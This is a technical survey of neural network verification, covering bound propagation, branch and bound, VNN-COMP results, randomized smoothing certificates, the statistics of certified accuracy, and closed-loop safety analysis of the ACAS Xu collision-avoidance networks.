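The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. A verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer to get linear lower and upper bounds on the whole network, whose extremes over a simple region are easy to find.

In the example, both units are on as long as r is at most 1, so the formula is exact: 9x − (9x − 9) = 9. Now take r = 1.4, so that x is between 0.6 and 3.4. The first unit is still always on, but the input to the second is between −1.2 and 7.2. Its upper line is (6/7)(h + 1.2), and substituting h = 3x − 3 gives

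f(x) ≥ 9x − (18/7)(3x − 1.8) ≈ 1.29x + 4.63.

The lowest value of this line in the region is 5.4, at x = 0.6, so the certificate holds. Using intervals instead would give a lowest possible score of −16.2. For any r between 1 and 2, the same calculation with the line gives a lowest score of 18 − 9r, which is above 4.5 whenever r is below 1.5. Linear relaxation therefore certifies the true radius.

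It isn't always exact. Suppose we want to prove that the score never exceeds 10 when x is between −1 and 2. The true maximum is 9, but both units are now unstable. Intervals give an upper bound of 18. With the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second, linear relaxation gives

f(x) ≤ (6 − 9α)x + 6 + 9α.

Setting α to 0 or 1 also gives 18. The best choice, α = 2/3, gives 12, which is much better, but a verifier would still have to return "unknown".

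### Branch and bound

A verifier that can't prove a property directly can split the problem into cases. In the last example, one case covers the inputs for which the second unit is off (x up to 1), and the other covers those for which it is on (x from 1 to 2). In the first case, only the first unit contributes to the score, and its upper line gives a bound of 9. In the second case, both units are on, and the score is exactly 9. Both bounds are below 10, which proves the property.

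Branch and bound repeats this step. It computes a bound for each part, discards the parts it has proved safe, and splits the rest again. It stops when no parts are left or when it finds an input that violates the property. Once a part has no unstable units, the network is linear there and the verifier can find the exact worst case. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. For networks with only a few inputs, splitting the range of an input often works better than splitting on a unit.

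Each split can double the number of parts, so 30 unstable units can produce about a billion. NP-completeness makes it unlikely that any method avoids such growth in every case. A verifier that was fast on every network would also quickly solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle for which no fast solver is known. Each clause in the puzzle lists three conditions, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network can add up the failures over all the clauses and use a few more units to rule out values between 0 and 1. Proving that the network's total never reaches zero then means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

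### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can make the same predictions and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The network

g(x) = 9 − 9·ReLU(1 − x)

also exceeds 4.5 exactly when x is above 0.5. It has only one unit, so there is no connection between units to lose. For r between 1 and 2, the output of that unit around x = 2 is at most r − 1, so the score is at least 18 − 9r. Plain intervals therefore certify the full radius of 1.5 for g, compared with 0.25 for f.

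Certified training looks for weights of this kind. At each step, the program propagates intervals around the training images and penalises the network for the worst scores the intervals allow. Huang and colleagues note that interval training is simple and fast but needs well-chosen settings, because the intervals are so loose for general networks. Training with linear relaxation gives tighter bounds but is typically slow. CROWN-IBP (2019) combines the two. Many later methods also mix in a loss from ordinary adversarial attacks, and this mixture lowers accuracy less than a pure worst-case loss does.

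*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six convolutional networks trained in this way. For each network, a leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The limits in the table are measured in the l-infinity norm.

| Images and limit | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
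|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

These guarantees are informative, but they come with lower accuracy, which falls to 57% on CIFAR-10 at the larger limit. At 2/255, the results show which network is easier to verify, but not which is more robust. The wide network appears less robust than the standard one, but if all the undecided images in the last column were robust, its share would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The undecided cases took about 35 days of computing time in total.

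### What the verification competition shows

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Teams submit programs, and the organisers run them on similarly priced rented machines. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes. A program earns 10 points for proving the property or finding an input that violates it, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

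α,β-CROWN won the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. It combines linear relaxation, whose slopes it tunes by optimisation, with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In 2025 it solved 2,575 cases in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The increase in solved cases doesn't measure progress, because the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24.

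Vibecheck took second place in 2026. It solved 3,108 cases, and the organisers counted none of its main-track answers as wrong. Two researchers built the verifier in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

The share of cases solved is 94% overall but varies widely between sets of problems. Almost a third of the cases involve tiny sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these cases, which raises its overall share. The table shows its results on seven of the 24 sets.

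| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
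| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its cases. In some of those cases, only a single pixel could change, and such a small region leaves few units unstable. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their cases remained unsolved, even though they have only two or three layers and their designers had replaced layer normalisation with something easier to verify. Even VGG-16 is small compared with the language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that Lamb and colleagues used as safety judges.

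The shares also depend on how the people who proposed each set chose its cases. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets and left out images that a basic form of linear relaxation could already certify, so the success rate on randomly chosen images would probably be higher. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. Comparing it with the winner gives an idea of what the refinements add. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. On a set of malware classifiers, however, it found 120 proofs to the winner's 121.

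A high score in the competition doesn't guarantee that every proof is correct. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The organisers had no counterexamples to refute the other 77, because the designers of this set had removed nearly all the images for which an attack succeeded. A program that always answered "true" would also have scored 100% on this set. ACT finished tenth overall, and the organisers counted ten of its answers elsewhere as wrong or unsupported, so its result on transformers is weak evidence. To catch such faults, the competition also includes problems with known answers, such as 3-SAT puzzles turned into networks, and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require proofs that another program can check.

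### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing avoids the difficulties of bound propagation by changing the classifier. It takes any base classifier and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier would choose most often under this noise. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing works with almost any architecture, whereas bound propagation usually requires special training and supports fewer kinds of network.

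The certified radius depends on the share of an image's noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to the winning class. Suppose it labels at least a share p of the copies "cat", where p is above 1/2. To compute the radius, we need to bound how far that share can fall when an attacker moves the image by a distance d.

We know nothing about the base classifier except p, so we have to assume the worst arrangement of its answers. Moving the image makes noisy copies ahead, in the direction of the move, more likely and copies behind less likely. The further behind a copy lies, the more its probability shrinks. The share of "cat" therefore falls most if the classifier answers "cat" for everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the move and something else for everything ahead of it.

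Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For "cat" to have a share of exactly p, the flat boundary must lie a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of the image. After the move, the boundary is only σ·Φ⁻¹(p) − d ahead, and the share has fallen to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This is above 1/2 as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). No other arrangement of answers loses more, so "cat" keeps its majority whatever the base classifier looks like, and the certified radius is

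radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. Lowering p to 0.9 reduces the radius to 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues proved this result in 2019 in a slightly more general form, which *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) restates. If the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes and no other class gets more than q, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). This version can give a certificate even when no class has an absolute majority. With σ = 0.5, for example, a class with 40% of the votes has a certified radius of about 0.26 if no other class gets more than 10%.

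### The price of sampling

Nobody can compute the exact share p for a large network, so the program estimates it by sampling. Hedayatnia and colleagues follow the usual procedure of classifying 100 noisy copies of an image to pick the likely winning class, then another 10,000 to find a lower bound on its share. They allow a 0.1% chance per image that this bound is wrong. If the network assigns 9,900 of the 10,000 copies to the winning class, the observed share is 0.99, but the lower bound on p is about 0.9865. With σ = 0.5, using the lower bound reduces the radius from 1.16 to about 1.11.

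Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. A class with a true share of p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. With a permitted failure chance of 0.001, the highest lower bound we can claim, even when all the votes agree, is therefore 0.001^(1/n). For 10,000 votes this is 0.99931, so the radius can't exceed 3.20σ. Ten times as many votes raise the ceiling only to 3.81σ. For much larger radii, the designer has to increase σ, but more noise makes the images harder to recognise.

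Certifying one image therefore takes 10,100 runs of the network, compared with a single run for a network whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. Cullen and colleagues point out that the runs can take place in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The deployed system needs more computation after certification, because it has to take a vote for every prediction and abstains if the vote is too close.

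### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so early work trained the base classifier on noisy images. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an l2 radius of 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues reached 71% by putting a diffusion model in front of the classifier. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and one step is enough to clean up a noisy photograph. The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so it also applies to a denoiser and a classifier together. Carlini and colleagues used a large pre-trained transformer as the classifier, with an ordinary accuracy of 88.6%, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Smoothing can thus certify networks far too large for bound propagation.

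The denoiser sometimes estimates the noise wrongly and produces an image that differs from the original in ways that cause the classifier to misclassify it. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for noise that makes the denoised images especially hard to classify, and train the classifier on those images. They use a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. The table compares their method with two versions of the 2022 approach, one with an unmodified classifier and one with a classifier trained on randomly noised and denoised images. The last column shows how much all the values of a 224 × 224 photograph could change together within each radius, in steps of 1/255.

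| l2 radius | Unmodified classifier | Trained on random noise | Trained on confusing noise | Change to every value, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 49% | 56% | 0.99 |
| 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% | 1.31 |
| 2.5 | 23% | 32% | 38% | 1.64 |
| 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% | 1.97 |

With σ = 0.5, the sampling ceiling limits the certified radius to 1.60, so the results for radii of 2.0 and above come from models with σ = 1. The extra noise lowers the new method's accuracy on unattacked images from 79% to 68%.

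These percentages come from only 100 test images, so each has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. The 74% at radius 0.5 is not clearly better than the 71% from 2022, although the new method reached it with a smaller classifier. The new method's lead over Lipschitz-bounded networks is much clearer, with 64% of images certified at radius 1 compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. But LipNeXt's certificates need only one run of the network and have no sampling error.

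### Why the radius shrinks for each pixel

An l2 radius of 1 covers a large change to a single pixel value but only a very small change to every value at once. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and changing each by t gives an l2 distance of t·√150,528, or about 388t. A radius of 1 therefore covers a change of only about 1/388 to every value, which is less than one step of 1/255.

To cover a change of 8/255 to every value, a common limit in research on small images, the radius must be about 12.2. With 10,000 votes, σ must then be at least 3.8, so the typical noise would be almost four times the range from black to white.

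A better analysis of the same votes can't remove this limit. A base classifier that looks only at the total brightness of an image has a flat boundary, perpendicular to the direction in which all the values rise together. This is the worst case in the derivation above. Its prediction changes as soon as every value moves by σ·Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, where d is the number of values. A method that uses only the share of votes can't distinguish this classifier from a more robust one, so it can't certify a larger l-infinity radius.

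Other kinds of noise don't help much either. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues proved that for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each value, the largest certifiable l-infinity radius also shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Blum and colleagues proved the same year that noise guaranteeing a given l-infinity radius for every base classifier must grow in proportion to √d on nearly all the values, so in large enough images it would overwhelm the picture.

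The theorems cover only certificates that must hold for every possible base classifier, so a method that uses more information about a particular network could do better. They show that the votes are not enough to rule out fragility to small changes, not that smoothed classifiers are actually fragile everywhere. They also don't apply to bound propagation, which can work with l-infinity regions directly.

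A higher resolution doesn't always reduce the guaranteed change per value. If we enlarge an image so that each pixel becomes a block of four identical ones, √d doubles. But the base classifier can average each block, which halves the noise, so σ can also double without loss of accuracy. The guaranteed change per value then stays the same. The problem arises when the extra values carry information that averaging would destroy.

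The limit matters much less on small images. For CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 0.5 covers every change of up to 2/255 per value, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 images at that radius. This is close to the 66.0% that bound propagation certified at 2/255 for the standard network in VNN-COMP. The smoothed guarantee also covers much larger changes to a few values.

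## What do certificates on test inputs say about new inputs?

For one network in VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images at a limit of 2/255. That figure comes from about 6,600 proofs, each covering the neighbourhood of one image. People usually read it as a forecast that about two thirds of new images would also get a certificate. This forecast is a statistical estimate, and it can be wrong even if every proof is correct.

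The proofs can't cover new images directly because the certified neighbourhoods are small compared with the distances between images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the l-infinity distance from each MNIST test image to the image closest to it. Even the closest pair was 0.33 apart, so a proof at a limit of 0.3, which is large for MNIST, covers no other test image. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that designers would like to certify every relevant neighbourhood, but nobody has formally described which ones are relevant. Designers use the test set instead, which gives no guarantee for the neighbourhoods it leaves out.

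### A percentage with a margin of error

Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that the network correctly classifies an input drawn from a fixed distribution and gives the same answer throughout the input's neighbourhood. The certified share of a test set is a conservative estimate of this probability, since a verifier can fail to certify a robust input.

Suppose a network is correct and certified on 7,000 of 10,000 test images. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000), or about 0.0046, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 69.1% to 70.9%. Smaller test sets give wider intervals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a figure of 49% on ImageNet, based on 500 images, so the interval runs from about 45% to 53%.

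These intervals assume that the test images played no part in choosing the network, but in certified training they often do. Kaulen and colleagues describe tuning on the test set as common practice, and did it themselves in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with those of earlier papers. They tried 300 settings per method and benchmark, using the results of earlier trials to choose later settings, so even the usual correction for picking the best of a fixed list doesn't strictly apply. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, test results were worse in almost every case. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise, although holding back a fifth of the training images for validation may explain some of the difference.

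### Rare failures

If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

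Certificates don't get around this. A certificate at 2/255 covers around 10^2147 versions of a CIFAR-10 image, but it still counts as one trial because they all come from the same original image. Three million trials would need a labelled test set 300 times the size of CIFAR-10's.

Current networks also fail far too often for the rule to help. The best LipNeXt that Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 fails to give a correct answer certified at an l2 radius of 36/255 on 18.3% of test images, or 183,000 per million. The network may be robust on many of those images, but nobody has proved it.

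### From training images to test images

A network can have certificates for nearly all its training images but for a much smaller share of new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. Its certified accuracy was almost perfect on the training set, even at an l2 radius of 1, but much lower on the test set at every radius. The network was large enough to fit the training images robustly, so its size didn't limit its performance on new ones.

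More training data helps improve certified accuracy. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the effect of adding between 1 and 10 million generated images to the training data. Networks with a larger gap between ordinary training and test accuracy tended to gain more certified accuracy.

In principle, a PAC-Bayes bound could turn certificates on training images into a guarantee for new ones. It would bound the adversarial risk, which is the expected loss when an attacker picks the worst input in each neighbourhood. If we count an example as a mistake unless the network classifies it correctly and has a certificate for it, every loss is still 0 or 1 and the usual formulas apply. But a valid bound has to be at least as large as the true risk, so for the network that memorised CIFAR-10, the complexity penalty would have to make up the whole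 difference in loss between training and test images.

Published bounds of this kind are still limited. Than and Phan list a 2024 result by Mustafa and colleagues as non-vacuous, but only for stochastic networks. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) gives bounds for linear models that, in the paper's words, "may appear conservative". *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) connects a margin-based bound to the certified radius of a smoothed classifier. For anyone who can set aside test images, the confidence interval is simpler and works for any network.

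### The same network with a different seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order in which training processes the data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested how much the seed affects certified robustness. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per image.

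They also split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks with the most certificates on one half had the most on the other. The table shows results for all the MNIST limits and three of the six Mars limits.

| Images | l-infinity limit | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
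| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars. That contrast arises partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set test accuracy.

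The MNIST spread is real, but it looks larger as a certified share than as a radius. Between limits of 0.006 and 0.008, the average certified share drops by about 30 percentage points for every 0.001 increase in the limit. A spread of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the typical radius, or about 14%. Some of the spread may also reflect how easy each network was to verify in five minutes rather than how robust it was.

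Le and Cao take the weak correlations on Mars as a sign that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on new images. Sampling noise seems a more likely explanation. A share measured on 50 images has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, which is as large as the spread between the Mars networks at most of the limits. Such noise would weaken the correlation even if the differences between networks carried over to new images. On MNIST, where the spread is far larger than the noise, the correlation is almost perfect. The Mars limits are also all below a quarter of one step on the 8-bit scale, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a certificate for an ordinary 8-bit image would cover no other 8-bit image.

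Le and Cao compare the spread in their results with eleven papers that report gains in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and call such gains unconvincing. Asking for confidence intervals is sensible, but the comparison is weak because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas most of those papers train networks specifically for robustness or certification. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated certified training with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points.

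Even so, the proofs behind a certified share hold only for one set of weights, so they no longer apply if a developer retrains the network. For an ordinary network, the old percentage may also be a poor guide to the new one.

### Attackers and changed data

The proof for an image holds wherever the image came from and whatever the rest of the data looks like, but the percentage of images certified depends on the mix. Suppose 80% of daytime photographs and 30% of night-time ones have certificates. If four fifths of the test set are daytime photographs, the certified share is 70%. If four fifths of the photographs in use are taken at night, the share is 40%.

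The average is irrelevant when an attacker can choose the starting image. If 70% of images are certified, the attacker can search the other 30% for one whose predicted class a small change will flip.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) measures how a modest change in the data can affect a classifier's ordinary and certified accuracy. It evaluates the same smoothed classifier on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,021 newer images that other researchers collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set. The first row shows ordinary accuracy, and the other rows show certified accuracy at an l2 radius.

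| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.7% | 65.0% | 17% |
| Certified at 0.3 | 55.3% | 39.1% | 29% |
| Certified at 0.5 | 39.2% | 24.0% | 39% |
| Certified at 0.7 | 24.0% | 11.9% | 50% |

At radius 0.5, the 95% interval from the original test set runs from about 38% to 40%, so the result on the new images is far outside it. The interval accounts for sampling error within one distribution, not for a change in distribution. Certified accuracy also fell by a larger proportion than ordinary accuracy, with the largest proportional drop at the largest radius, because the votes on the new images were closer.

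Deliberate corruption can do more damage. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that the certified robustness of smoothed classifiers fell by up to 56% on altered CIFAR-10 images. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports that certified training helped with most kinds of corruption of MNIST digits, though not with changes in brightness. However, the ranking of networks by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with their ranking on corrupted digits.

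Some theorems extend a guarantee to changed data, but they need further assumptions. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a proved limit on a network's sensitivity to bound its expected loss after a shift. The paper assumes that the distribution of inputs has moved by no more than a known amount and that the relation between inputs and correct labels has not changed. Nobody can check the second assumption without labels for the new data.

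### Certifying each input as it arrives

A system can avoid relying on a forecast from test inputs by computing a certificate for every input it receives and refusing to answer without one. The abstaining networks of Leino and colleagues work this way. This also protects against attackers. If an attacker alters an image by no more than ε and the system certifies its answer for the altered image within ε, the original image gets the same answer.

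The attacker can still force a refusal. With a known Lipschitz constant, moving an image by ε can reduce its certified radius by up to ε. If the system requires a radius of ε before it answers, the original image therefore needs a radius of 2ε to guarantee an answer. The best LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 certifies 81.7% of test images at 36/255, but only 68.6% at twice that radius. If the system requires 36/255 and the attacker can move images that far, the guarantee of a correct answer covers 68.6% of the test images.

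The time needed to certify a new input depends on the method. Complete verification can take many minutes per image, and Brau and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size. Khilji and colleagues needed about 0.76 seconds per image for smoothing, using a small classifier and one consumer graphics card. A Lipschitz certificate needs only the network's scores and a constant computed in advance. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) puts the time for this check at milliseconds per input.

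Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a certifier of this kind and proved its code correct with a program verifier. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds, regardless of network size. The table shows what would happen if a system answered only when it had a certificate. The last column follows from the paper's numbers.

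| Images | l2 radius | Accuracy if it always answers | Share answered | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.1% | 77.9% |

On MNIST, attacks changed the network's answer on about 2.5% of the test images, so at most 1.7 of the 4.3 percentage points refused could be robust images that were refused unnecessarily. The CIFAR-10 system would refuse more than half of all images, and some of its certified answers would still be wrong. A person or another system also has to handle the refused inputs, and refusing may itself be unsafe for a machine that must act at once.

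A certificate doesn't require a label, so an operator can monitor how often the system refuses an input. A rising refusal rate would reveal a shift like the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1. But the rate stays the same if the correct answers change while the inputs look the same.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how much that second kind of shift can harm systems that answer only when past data suggest they will be right. The statistical guarantees on the accuracy of their answers hold only for the distribution that supplied the data. When 30% of requests were outside the scope of one system, the accuracy of its answers fell to 75.3%. Adjusting exactly for the new mix restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers changed instead, repairing a 5% shift required fresh labels and roughly halved the share of requests answered. At 10%,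 the recalibrated system answered no requests. Monitoring detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

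## Have proofs over input regions shown a physical system to be safe?

A classifier can refuse to answer, but a controller usually has to keep acting, and its outputs affect its next inputs. Proofs about controllers therefore address two kinds of property. An open-loop property concerns a single run of the network, such as "if an aircraft approaches head-on, advise a turn". A closed-loop property concerns the network and the system it steers over time, such as "the aircraft never collide". The best-studied case is a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Researchers proved open-loop properties of these networks years before anyone tested the closed-loop property across the full operating range.

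### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near, the system advises its own aircraft whether and how to turn. Its designers worked out the best advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. The table's size raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained networks to imitate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the networks of this early prototype take up less than 3 megabytes.

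Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the own aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

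Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties. Each property specifies what a network's scores should be throughout a region of inputs.

| Situation | Required output | Networks with a reported result | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" stays below a set value | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished |
| The same | "Clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
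| Intruder close, approaching head-on | Some turn | 42 | All proved |
| Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly | Some turn | 42 | All proved |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder far away (two properties) | "Clear" | 2 | Both proved |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Unfinished |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | Refuted |
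| Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |

Katz and colleagues report that the 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The failure after a weak left turn was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

The 41 proofs of the first property took Reluplex about 110 hours, or more than two and a half hours each on average. The same ten properties are still part of VNN-COMP, where Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per case in 2026.

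### Why a correct advisory may not prevent a collision

The proof of the head-on property shows that the network advises a turn, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision. It covers a very narrow region, with distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, the own aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. The two aircraft are therefore less than a second from meeting, and even a strong turn moves the own aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. If the aircraft are already at the same height, they will pass within 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises.

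To avoid the collision, the network would have had to advise a suitable turn many seconds earlier and then keep advising it. No property of a single run can show this unless someone also proves how the aircraft moves between runs. A sequence of advisories can also fail even if each one looks reasonable, for example if a left turn cancels an earlier right turn. Katz and colleagues left to future work the question of whether following the advisories prevents collisions.

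### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop property for the same 45 networks. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the own aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real flights are less orderly, but a system should at least be safe under these conditions.

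An encounter counts as a collision here if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Aviation calls this a near mid-air collision. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, describe working backwards through a network, to find all the inputs that lead to a given output, as particularly challenging. Bak and Tran avoid this difficulty by rounding the relative position to a grid of 500 feet, the speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and the heading to steps of 1.5 degrees before each run. All the states in one cell of this grid give the network the same input, so a single run gives its advisory for the whole cell. This works for a network of any size or type, as long as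 it has few inputs.

The search then has three steps:

1. Divide the collision states into parts. By symmetry, the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. The own aircraft then has 4 position squares, 11 speed ranges and 240 heading ranges, and the intruder has 12 speed ranges. With five possible last advisories, and vertical separation either already lost or still shrinking, this makes 1,267,200 parts.
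2. Step back one second. The last advisory determines how the own aircraft was turning, so the program can calculate exactly where both aircraft were a second earlier.
3. Check which of those earlier states are possible. The program runs the networks on every cell that the earlier set overlaps, and keeps only the cells where a network really gives the advisory in question. If the set overlaps nine cells and eight of them give that advisory, the search continues from those eight.

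The program repeats the last two steps. If every chain dies out, no encounter can end in that part of the collision states. If a chain reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the system with rounded inputs has a collision. The program then simulates that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, the program makes the grid finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this procedure eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one.

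### Collisions within a minute

The search usually found an encounter in which the original networks allowed a collision in less than a minute. In one, the own aircraft flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way.

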